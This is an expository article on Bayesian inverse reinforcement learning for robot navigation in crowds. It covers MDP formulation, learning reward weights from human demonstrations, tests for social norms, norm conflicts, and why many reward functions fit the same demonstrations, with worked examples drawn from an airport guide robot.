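# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for robot navigation from human demonstrations

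## Robot navigation as a decision problem with an unknown reward

A service robot that guides passengers through an airport often has to choose between a short path through a group of people and a longer path around it. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a way to make such choices based on human examples. It infers a reward function (a rule that scores what the robot does) from recorded paths of people walking or steering the robot, and expresses the remaining uncertainty about that rule as a probability distribution.

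*SPENCER* (Triebel, Arras and colleagues, 2015) describes a human-sized robot built to guide passengers with connecting flights from their arrival gate to passport control at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. A standard path planner looks for the shortest path that the robot can execute. SPENCER's planner trades length off against a penalty for breaking social rules, for example by crossing through a group. Length still matters because the passengers have a flight to catch. Kai Arras, who coordinated the project, told KLM, the airline involved, that there was "a lot of time pressure" in a place where the robot must also behave acceptably. In the project's final test, in March 2016, the robot guided passengers through the crowded airport, according to *Spencer*, a news item from Örebro University, one of the project's partners.

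We need a model of the whole crossing to calculate how much longer the detour can be before the robot should cut through the group instead. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

### The crossing as a Markov decision process

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by five components, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma\rangle$. In the airport hall they are:

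- $S$, the states: where the robot is, which way it faces, and where the people are. A state has to hold everything about the past that matters for the future, so if people's walking speeds matter, they belong in the state too.
- $A$, the actions: the short movements open to the robot, such as half a metre forward.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition probabilities: how likely action $a$ in state $s$ is to lead to state $s'$. The robot's wheels are fairly predictable. The people are less so.
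- $R(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A cost is a negative reward.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action for each state. Its value in a state is the discounted reward that the robot can expect from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

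The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is nearly the same quantity, except that the robot takes action $a$ first, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. It therefore splits into the reward for the first step and the value of wherever that step leads, which is the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

The optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy in every state. Its Q-value, $Q^*$, satisfies a version of the equation in which the robot picks the best available action at each later step:

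$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The optimal policy is to take the action with the highest $Q^*$ in the current state. One way to compute $Q^*$ is value iteration, which starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that the procedure converges to the optimal values, but it needs the full transition model and requires a lot of computation when there are many states and actions. The amount of computation matters here because many methods for inferring rewards have to solve this problem again for each reward they try.

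Some invented numbers make the airport choice concrete. Suppose the path through the group takes 4 steps and the path around it takes 7. Each step costs 1, and passing between two people in conversation costs an extra $c$, which falls due on the second step. The robot cannot change paths once it has set off. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$Q^*(s, \text{through}) = -(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) - 0.9c \approx -3.44 - 0.9c$$

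$$Q^*(s, \text{around}) \approx -5.22$$

The detour is better when $c$ exceeds about 1.98. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the threshold would be 3. Discounting lowers it because the detour's extra steps come at the end, where discounting shrinks them most. So $\gamma$ affects how readily the robot takes the detour. The threshold also depends on the transition probabilities. If the group has an even chance of breaking up before the robot reaches it, the expected penalty for crossing halves and the threshold roughly doubles, to 3.95.

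### From weights to a cost map

Most work on navigation builds the reward from features, which are measurable properties of a state or path, such as the distance to the nearest person. The simplest form is a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

The example above has this form. One feature equals 1 at every step and has weight $-1$; the other equals 1 when the robot passes between two people and has weight $-c$. The sum is linear in the features, but a feature can be any function of the scene, such as one that equals 1 if someone is within a metre and 0 otherwise.

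A linear reward has a convenient consequence. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature along the paths that a policy produces. Then the value of the policy is $V^\pi = w^\top \mu(\pi)$. For the path through the group $\mu$ is $(3.44,\ 0.9)$, and for the detour it is $(5.22,\ 0)$. Neither pair depends on the weights, so rescoring a given path under new weights takes one multiplication. (Finding the *best* path under the new weights still means solving the MDP.)

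When the features depend only on location, the reward becomes a cost map. Each cell of the floor gets the cost $-w^\top\phi(s)$, and a path planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost. That path is also optimal for the MDP if movements succeed reliably, no cost is negative and there is no discounting. The robot has to update the map as its sensors track moving people.

For SPENCER, Triebel and colleagues learned such a map with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. They inferred a distribution over rewards and kept only the most probable one, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The resulting map has high costs around people and along the "social links" between people who belong together. The cost along these links corresponds to $c$ in the example, spread over an area of the floor. A planner then searched the map for a low-cost path by growing a tree of movements the robot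 could execute. These experiments used a pedestrian simulator because testing the real robot in large crowds was too expensive.

### Why a reward is hard to write by hand

Someone has to specify $c$, which is difficult because delay is measured in seconds and detours in metres, but discomfort has no natural unit. A designer has no instrument for measuring how many seconds of delay equal one interrupted conversation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives this difficulty as its reason for learning rewards in tasks such as driving. A designer may know what matters but be unable to specify the exact trade-offs.

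*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses a hand-written reward. The robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. It also loses $(0.2 - d) \times 0.25 / 2$ at every quarter-second step when its distance $d$ from a person is less than 0.2 metres. Two further terms reward progress towards the goal, with a weight of 0.03, and penalise fast turning, with a weight of 0.0075.

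A robot ten centimetres from a person loses 0.0125 of reward per step, or 0.05 per second. Ignoring discounting, one second at that distance carries the same penalty as driving into an obstacle, and ten seconds carry the same penalty as driving into the person. It seems doubtful that anyone has considered the trade-offs this reward implies and believes they are right.

Reward coefficients also help make the learning work. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses coefficients chosen through preliminary training runs to balance the magnitudes of the reward terms. This is a sensible way to train a robot, but balanced magnitudes are not evidence about what pedestrians mind.

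The number of relevant factors also keeps growing. The same leg-sensing robot is penalized more for a collision if it kept advancing toward a pedestrian visible ahead than if it had no chance to yield, and a new reward term encourages it to stop when someone crosses its path. Other factors are ones that few designers would think of without observing people. At Schiphol, Triebel and colleagues found that passengers keep clear of the space in front of information monitors, so a considerate robot should not pass between them and the screen.

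A factor left out of the reward has a weight of zero, not an unknown weight, so the robot will sacrifice it for any gain elsewhere, however small. The reward with the 0.2-metre threshold has no term for groups. If two people talk while standing two metres apart, a robot of ordinary width can pass between them without coming within 0.2 metres of either. That path incurs no penalty and is shorter than going around them, so the robot takes it. Gammelli and colleagues warn more generally that optimisation can exploit a reward in ways its designer did not intend. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (Kartal, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) objects that handcrafted rewards reduce social behaviour to static criteria.

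Arora and Doshi accept that rough hand-written rewards are enough in many domains, but say that problems arise when a task requires a delicate balance between several conflicting attributes. Crossing a crowded hall looks like a clear example of such a task.

### Showing instead of specifying

A person who could not state $c$ can still walk the robot across the hall. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that writing a policy by hand is the most direct way to automate a task, but it is often easier to write a reward and let reinforcement learning find the policy. If the reward is also too hard to write, one can try to learn it. Even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward, and tasks that involve people need far more complex ones. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*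 (2008) is motivated by a similar difficulty with a robotic car, whose planner needed careful tuning of the trade-offs between cost terms, although a few good trajectories were easy to demonstrate.

Learning from demonstration is also safer, since a robot that learns by trial and error among passengers puts them at risk when it makes mistakes. Gammelli and colleagues add that reinforcement learning may be the better choice where experience is easy to collect, for instance in a good simulator. This condition is hard to meet for crowds, because the simulated people have to react to the robot as real people would.

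Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. Arora and Doshi define it slightly more loosely as finding the reward that best explains a set $D$ of demonstrations, each a sequence $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots$, given an MDP without its reward. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, takes experience that includes rewards and produces a policy. Once IRL has produced a reward, the robot still needs reinforcement learning or a planner to turn that reward into movement.

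Behaviour cloning uses the same recordings more directly. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output, so it needs no reward or planning. Its main weakness is what Gammelli and colleagues call covariate shift. If the cloned policy takes the robot slightly closer to a group than any demonstrator went, the recordings contain no examples of what to do there, so the next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

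Compounding error can be reduced. In DAgger, the robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset, though this takes more of the expert's time. Kartal and colleagues train on whole trajectories instead of single steps, partly to curb the accumulation of errors, and their system outperformed established data-driven baselines in simulation and on a real-world dataset. Compounding error is therefore not a decisive objection to copying. How IRL responds when the hall changes is a better reason to prefer it.

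### What carries over to another hall

Gammelli and colleagues explain the difference between cloning a policy and IRL with a car that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may include "turn right at this intersection", which is no help at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that applies on any street. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list this as a presupposition of the method, which seems accurate.

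An optimal policy depends on the reward, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If the robot moves onto a slippery floor or a corridor is closed, the transitions change, and the old policy may be wrong in ways that are hard to repair piecemeal. The reward describes what is desirable, so it can stay the same, and the planner computes a new policy from it. Arora and Doshi argue that a slight change in transition noise is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward remains transferable. If the new environment has additional states, the reward probably only needs to be extended to them.

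That extension depends on the features. A reward that lists a separate number for each square metre of Schiphol gives no values for Frankfurt. A weight on "distance to the line between two people who are talking" carries over, provided that the feature still measures the same thing there. Suppose the robot's software counts any two people who stand close together as a pair, which may be accurate enough in the hall where the demonstrations took place. In front of passport control, it would detect pairs all along a queue of strangers, and a robot with the same learned weight would try hard to avoid crossing a line that people cross all day, because the feature no longer measures what the demonstrators cared about. Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, accordingly treat the selection of features as a crucial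 design choice, even though they value IRL for modelling the factors that motivate people's actions instead of the actions themselves.

A neural network can replace part of that choice by computing the cost map from the scene. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this from a few demonstrations, with the aim of extrapolating beyond them. The robot learned to yield to oncoming traffic in a photo-realistic simulation of one robot and one person at a narrow crossing. This gives some support for transfer, but the test was much simpler than an airport.

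What remains is how to infer the weights. Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations, and demonstrators make mistakes, so picking one reward and discarding the rest throws information away. Okal and Arras (2016), in *Practical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation*, chose the Bayesian form of IRL for these two reasons. It rests on Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

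The prior $P(R)$ is the belief about the reward before seeing any demonstrations. The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability that the demonstrator would have produced these paths if $R$ were the true reward. The posterior $P(R \mid D)$ is the belief after seeing the demonstrations. Dividing by $P(D)$ only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

In the two-path example, suppose that the prior on $c$ is uniform between 0 and 10 and that a demonstrator who never errs takes the detour. The likelihood of that choice is 1 for every $c$ above 1.98 and 0 for every $c$ below it, so the posterior is uniform between 1.98 and 10. The single detour rules out about a fifth of the range but does not distinguish among the remaining values.

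## What makes a robot's path normative

A demonstrator who steers the robot around a group may be obeying a rule, or may simply prefer that side of the hall. Only a rule would make the detour *normative*, meaning that it follows a set of norms. *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) describes social norms as unwritten rules, shared within a group, by which people judge each other's behaviour. For a robot, the set can also include formal rules such as traffic regulations. Finding out whether a robot has learned such rules requires a way to check a path against them.

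### Norms as tests

A formal definition for service robots starts from three things. The environment $C$ consists of the space and everything in it, including people's positions, attributes such as "carrying luggage", and relations, such as a 0.7 probability that two people are a couple. The percepts $P$ are what the robot's sensors and software report about the environment. The trajectory $\xi$ is the series of positions through which the robot actually moves. Then:

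- A norm test is a function $\mu(C, P, \xi)$ that returns 1 if the trajectory adheres to the norm and 0 if it does not.
- A norm is a property of the environment, the percepts and the robot's actions, together with a set of tests for adherence. A trajectory adheres to the norm only if it passes all of them.
- Behaviour is normative if and only if its trajectory passes every test of every norm:

$$\mu_{k,m}(C, P, \xi) = 1 \quad \text{for every norm } k \text{ and each of its tests } m$$

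Percepts matter because a robot cannot respect a group that it has not detected.

Two norms for crowded halls show what the tests look like. The first tells the robot to minimise intrusions into the space around people. Its distances come from proxemics, the study of interpersonal distance that the anthropologist Edward Hall founded: personal space extends from 0.45 to 1.2 metres, and social space from 1.2 to 3.6 metres. With $x_r^t$ for the robot's position at time $t$ and $x_i^t$ for person $i$'s, the personal-space test counts intrusions and compares the count with a threshold:

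$$\zeta_P = \sum_t \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\lVert x_r^t - x_i^t \rVert < 1.2\right], \qquad \mu_P = 1 \text{ if } \zeta_P \le \alpha_P$$

The count has to include distances below 0.45 metres, because otherwise the robot could pass the test by coming closer. The test for social space has the same form, with its own radius and threshold.

Whether a path counts as normative depends heavily on the thresholds, which the designer has to find by experiment. A circle with a radius of 3.6 metres covers about 41 square metres. In a hall with one person per 10 square metres, the robot will have about four people inside that circle, so a threshold of zero would keep it out of the hall. Driving the same path at half the speed doubles the number of intrusions, because the robot spends twice as many time steps near each person.

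The second norm tells the robot to minimise disturbance to people who are interacting, for example by not crossing through a group. Their interaction area is a polygon, or a line if there are two of them. One published form of the test adds up the robot's distances to all the interaction areas $x_s^k$:

$$\zeta_r = \sum_t \sum_k \text{dist}(x_r^t, x_s^k), \qquad \mu_r = 1 \text{ if } \zeta_r \le \alpha_R$$

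Taken literally, this criterion is backwards. Suppose a robot passes between two people, and its distances from the line joining them at successive steps are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 metres, which add up to 6. A path around them that stays 2 metres from the line for seven steps adds up to 14. With a threshold of 10, the path between the people would count as normative and the detour would not. Counting the steps on which the robot is within half a metre of the line would give the intended result.

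### Normative, safe, efficient, human-like and comfortable

If two people are talking three metres apart, a robot can roll slowly between them without endangering anyone. That path is safe and efficient, but it is not normative. A robot can also follow a norm unsafely, for example by keeping to the correct side of a corridor but taking a blind corner too fast.

A path copied from a passenger who pushes through a queue to catch a flight is human-like, but it breaks a norm. Comfort also differs from following norms. A robot that stays 1.3 metres from everyone passes the personal-space test even if it jitters and changes speed abruptly. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists jitter and unacceptable speed among the things that make people uncomfortable. Someone who does not mind a robot at 0.8 metres is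 comfortable with a path that fails the personal-space test.

Following norms often lengthens a robot's path, but it does not always make the robot arrive later. In a dense crowd, a robot can follow behind a person who is heading roughly its way, which takes it farther but makes it less likely to get stuck. Suppose the direct path takes 20 seconds, with a 30% chance of a blockage that adds another 40. The expected time is 32 seconds, so a path behind the person that reliably takes 26 seconds is faster on average.

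Whether slipstreaming is a norm is debatable. Nobody would criticize a robot for not doing it, and a planner that predicted the crowd well enough would find it as a tactic. It also conflicts with the first norm above, because a robot that follows one metre behind someone is constantly inside that person's personal space.

Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot more broadly, as one that reaches its goals while the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced". They list eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity and appropriateness to context. Complying with norms falls under only one of these, social competency. The first seven are objectives to optimise, and context determines how much each one counts. For example, when a hospital robot brings an emergency drug to a doctor,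 politeness matters less than arriving. Under the all-tests definition, this robot's path is not normative if it brushes past someone, unless the tests contain an exception for emergencies. The weighted view seems closer to how people judge behaviour, but with the tests, anyone who has the recorded path can recompute the result.

Legibility, the ease with which observers can infer what the robot intends, is also distinct from following norms. A robot in an American corridor that veers clearly to the left is legible but breaks the convention of keeping right. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared robots that signalled their destination with robots that signalled the side on which they would pass. In a hallway study with 45 participants, people moved more smoothly around the robots that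 signalled a side, particularly when the robot updated its choice as the encounter developed. They also found these robots less demanding to deal with. This suggests that a passing convention is useful because it lets oncoming pedestrians know in advance what matters most to them, the side on which the robot will pass.

### When a weighted reward can express a norm

Inverse reinforcement learning usually produces weights that trade norm violations against path length; it does not produce tests that a path must pass. According to *SoGuDiff* (2026), encoding norms as weighted terms in a navigation cost is a long-established practice, whether designers set the weights by hand or recover them from demonstrations. Recent systems still use this approach. *SocialNav* (2025) trains a large navigation model partly by reinforcement learning with norm-aware rewards, on the grounds that standard imitation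 learning is not enough to align a robot with social norms.

A weight and a test can disagree. Suppose that a hall offers three paths, and that the norm tolerates at most three intrusions:

| Path | Length (m) | Intrusions | Cost with weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 6 | $10 + 6w$ |
| Middle | 14 | 3 | $14 + 3w$ |
| Wide | 16 | 0 | $16$ |

The middle path is the shortest one that passes the test. Its cost is lower than the straight path's only if $w$ is above 1.33, and lower than the wide path's only if $w$ is below 0.67, so no weight gives it the lowest cost. A robot that chose between the straight and wide paths by coin toss would average three intrusions and 13 metres, which looks better than the middle path when intrusions and length are considered together, but it would break the norm about half the time.

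When no violations are tolerated, a weight on violations can enforce the norm if the robot can detect a violation from the current state and action. Suppose a path without violations exists and is at most 60 metres longer than the shortest path of all. A penalty of more than 60 metres per violation then makes every violating path rank below the violation-free one, so "never cross a group" and "crossing a group carries a 61-metre penalty" produce the same behaviour.

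The tests and the weighted reward are no longer equivalent when every path fails at least one test. The weighted reward still ranks the paths, but the tests do not show which failure is mildest. The same problem arises when pedestrians are unpredictable, because the robot can make a violation less likely but can rarely rule it out.

Other norms depend on history. At a doorway, the robot should let whoever arrived first go first, but a snapshot of the scene does not show who that was. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, object that rewards on the current state cannot capture norms that extend over time, and that rewards are hard to interpret and to generalise to new environments. The first objection applies more to the state than to the reward. If the state includes the order of arrival, an ordinary reward can penalise queue-jumping, and if it includes the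 number of intrusions so far, a reward can express the three-intrusion limit. Adding this history to the state makes the decision problem larger.

Demonstrations may not reveal which kind of rule the demonstrator follows. In the two-path example, one detour showed only that the penalty $c$ was above 1.98. This is compatible with both an absolute prohibition and a fairly mild preference.

### Norms that change with place and situation

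A test written for one country may be wrong in another. Triebel and colleagues report an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina about a robot that approaches a small group. Respondents preferred the robot to stay out of their intimate space, as a person would, but Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than the others. *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014), the survey paper, is about a robot that approaches people to start an interaction, so it is weaker evidence about how much distance a robot should keep when it drives past. Respondents also answered a questionnaire and did not have a real robot approaching them.

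The differences are starker in which side of a walkway people use. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACME* that people prefer the right in the United States, Spain and Germany and the left in Singapore, Japan and India, so a robot trained always to keep to one side may look compliant in one country and noncompliant in another. To help robots learn such differences, they collected 29 hours of robot recordings at eight sites in five countries. Seven of the sites are university campuses, where people may not walk as they do elsewhere in the country.

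The formal definition can accommodate this, because a test takes the environment as an input and its threshold can vary by country. This works for corridors but less well at Schiphol, where passengers from all three surveyed countries may stand in the same hall. A robot that guessed people's nationality to decide how close to come would probably cause more offence than one that gave everyone the larger distance.

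Norms also switch on and off within a single building. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a domestic robot for which privacy matters at the bathroom door but not at the kitchen door. Their method learns a separate reward $R_k$ for each norm, with $R_0$ for the task itself, and an activation function $\varphi_k$ that estimates how much each one matters in state $s$ and context $c$:

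$$R(s,c) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \varphi_k(s,c)\, R_k(s), \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{K} \varphi_k(s,c) = 1$$

Using separate rewards is close to a formal version of the idea that context weights the other principles. It also saves computation, because the work grows linearly with the number of norms. If the context were part of the state instead, the number of states would grow exponentially with the number of contextual factors.

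Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a waiter on a 15-by-15 grid had to serve guests who wanted something and avoid the rest. In the other, a supply car had to meet a marathon runner at a supply point, but only if the runner was taking a break. Both the method and Bayesian IRL learned the tasks with one guest or one supply point. Both also succeeded with five guests, but with five supply points Bayesian IRL was worse at learning when to help. Bayesian IRL's run time grew exponentially with the number of guests or supply points, although it was still faster at the sizes tested.

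The saving depends on the assumption that the robot's actions do not affect the context. This is reasonable for the runner, who moves on whether or not the car arrives. It works poorly in a crowded hall, because people interrupt their conversations and step aside when a robot approaches, which changes the norms that apply.

### When norms conflict

If someone stands in the middle of a corridor two metres wide, a robot cannot get past without coming within 1.2 metres of that person. A robot guiding passengers also should not abandon them. Marpally and colleagues point out that a robot trained to keep a fixed minimum distance from everyone is likely to freeze in such places.

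Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, propose a hybrid of logic and decision theory for these cases. They state each norm in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as G ("at every step from now on"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"). For example, "never intrude" becomes $G\,\neg\textit{intrude}$. Norms conflict when every policy has zero probability of satisfying them all, so maximising that probability gives no guidance.

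Their solution is to let the robot suspend a norm for some time steps, with a penalty for each one. The violation cost of a path is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the norm. If the robot intrudes at steps 2, 3 and 4 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the violation cost is $0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 \approx 2.2$. The robot then minimises a weighted sum of these costs over all its norms. The method therefore still uses weights, but they are attached to explicit statements that a person can read. A robot that cuts through a conversation quickly still intrudes on it, and Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that violations of real moral norms probably do not get worse simply in proportion to how long they last.

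In their 2018 paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz infer the weights of norms from behaviour. They tested their algorithm on a 3-by-3 grid where the agent's goal was to reach a good cell, with a bad cell directly in the way. Depending on the relative weight of avoiding the bad cell, the best behaviour was to go straight through it, go around by the centre, take the longest way around, or give up on the good cell. From ten short episodes of each behaviour, the algorithm found weights in the correct range for all four and reproduced the policy exactly for three. The inferred weights were sometimes well off. For example, the algorithm estimated true weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as 0.67 and 0.33. The run time is exponential in the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical on real systems.

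### Regularities in how people walk

Both approaches need someone to specify the candidate norms, whether as features or as logical statements. A robot could instead watch people and treat what most of them do as the rule. Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, built a robotic wheelchair, Vulcan, that does this. It records each pedestrian's position across the width of a corridor, from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right, and counts how often each position occurs. Its planner then penalizes positions that people seldom use.

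Johnson and Kuipers drove the wheelchair around campus corridors for about 90 minutes with the learned preference and 90 minutes without it, among people who did not know about the experiment. With the preference, its average position moved from 0.48 to 0.66, and it passed oncoming pedestrians on their correct side in 88.5% of 61 encounters, compared with 59.5% of 42 encounters without it. The wheelchair followed the convention more often but was no safer, since the passing distance barely changed, at 0.52 and 0.50 metres.

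The pedestrians also moved, from 0.55 to 0.62, a shift of 15 to 20 centimetres. Johnson and Kuipers read this as stronger adherence to the norm and conjecture that the wheelchair's behaviour had become easier to predict. The shift could be more simply explained as obstacle avoidance, because a wheelchair on its own right leaves more room on the oncoming pedestrian's right.

Keeping right in the United States is both a regularity and a norm, so the wheelchair's inference was correct. The same method would have assigned equal confidence to a bias caused by a row of radiators along the left wall. At Schiphol, where Triebel and colleagues analysed two days of video, groups tended to walk in rows of two or three. No rule requires this, and it would be absurd for a robot to move its passengers into rows. A norm against driving between the rows is more plausible, but it differs from the regularity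 that people walk in them. Likewise, the habit of keeping clear of the information monitors differs from the norm against blocking people's view of them.

People seem to draw this distinction by watching how others react. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) treat a norm as a constraint shared by everyone in a setting, whereas desires differ from person to person. They asked 200 Americans about short illustrated stories, such as one in which a diner leaves a tray on the table. Participants' belief in a norm of returning trays fell when they saw the tray left behind and rose again when they saw a bystander ask the diner to return it.

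The same reasoning applies to the monitors. If people would avoid the space in front of a screen equally often with or without a norm, seeing them avoid it is not evidence for or against the norm. Suppose someone walks through and gets an annoyed look, which has a probability of 0.3 if the norm exists and 0.02 if it does not. Belief in the norm then rises from 50% to about 94%. Recordings of a person steering a robot with a joystick rarely contain annoyed looks, so a weight inferred from them may reflect either a rule shared by everyone in the hall or one operator's taste.

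## Why many reward functions fit the same demonstrations

Recordings do not fully reveal even one operator's preferences. If the operator never erred and the recordings showed the right action in every state of the hall, many different reward functions would still explain them. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal.

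### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Take an MDP with finitely many states and a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state. Label the actions so that the demonstrated policy takes $a_1$ everywhere, which is harmless because the label can stand for a different movement in each state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row $s$ holds the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in $s$, and write $R$ and $V$ as vectors with one entry per state. The Bellman equation for the policy is then $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, and solving it for $V$ gives

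$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

The policy is optimal if and only if no other action leads, on average, to a better next state. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the robot does, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \ne a_1$$

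*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh at Seoul National University, proves this result in essentially these steps. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the inequalities are strict if and only if the policy is the only optimal one.

A constant reward always meets the condition. If every state has reward $k$, every state has value $k/(1-\gamma)$. Each row of $P_{a_1}$ and of $P_a$ sums to 1, so the expected next value is the same under both actions, and the left-hand side is zero. All paths are equally good under this reward, so the demonstrated path is optimal.

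Many rewards still fit after constant rewards are ruled out. In a hall with 1,000 cells and five actions, the reward has 1,000 unknown values, constrained by 4,000 inequalities and no equations. Any reward that satisfies all the inequalities strictly will still do so after a small enough change in every cell. If two rewards each make the policy optimal, their sum does too.

### Scaling and shaping

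Some of these differences never affect what the robot does in the hall. Multiplying a reward by a positive number $k$ multiplies the value of every policy by $k$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A robot penalized 1 per step and 4 for crossing a group therefore has the same best paths as one penalized 10 and 40.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and pay the robot for moving towards higher potential:

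$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path from $s_0$, each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every path from $s_0$ changes in value by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

For example, one empty cell of the hall could have a potential of 50 and every other cell a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot gains 45 for entering the cell and loses 50 for leaving it on the next step. Discounting reduces that loss to 45, so the two cancel. The large values make an ordinary piece of floor seem important even though they don't change the robot's behavior, so it is hard to tell from a learned reward what people mind.

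### Three rewards for one policy

Reward functions that differ by more than scaling and shaping can also fit the same demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states, $s_0$ to $s_3$, and two actions. The demonstrator always takes $a_1$. In $s_1$, this action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. All other movements are deterministic, and the policy keeps returning to $s_1$. The demonstrator may value $s_1$ itself, but may equally want to reach $s_2$ or $s_3$ and pass through $s_1$ only because it sometimes leads to them.

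A calculation confirms this once the remaining movements are fixed. Suppose that $a_1$ leads from the other three states to $s_1$, that $a_2$ always leads to $s_0$, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Placing a reward of 1 in a single state gives these values for the demonstrated policy:

| State with the reward | $V(s_0)$ | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | $V(s_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 5.84 | 6.49 | 5.84 | 5.84 |
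| $s_2$ | 1.58 | 1.75 | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| $s_3$ | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 2.58 |

In every row, $s_1$ has a higher value than $s_0$, so $a_1$ is the better action in $s_0$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. In $s_1$, taking $a_1$ gives an average next-state value of 6.10 in the first row and 1.95 in the other two, which is also higher than the value of $s_0$. The policy is therefore optimal under all three reward functions, and no number of further demonstrations in the same environment would distinguish between them.

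If a door opened directly from $s_0$ to $s_2$, a robot that values $s_2$ should use it, since 2.58 is more than 1.75. A robot with either of the other rewards should ignore the door. Ramachandran and Amir use their example to argue for a probability distribution over rewards.

### When the ambiguity changes the path

Even shaping can become harmful when the robot plans under different conditions from those in which it learned. The discount factor is one such condition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines rewards that differ by shaping under one discount factor when a robot evaluates them under another. If $\gamma_1$ applied during learning and $\gamma_2$ applies during planning, the added terms no longer cancel:

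$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_2^t\left[\gamma_1\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_2^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

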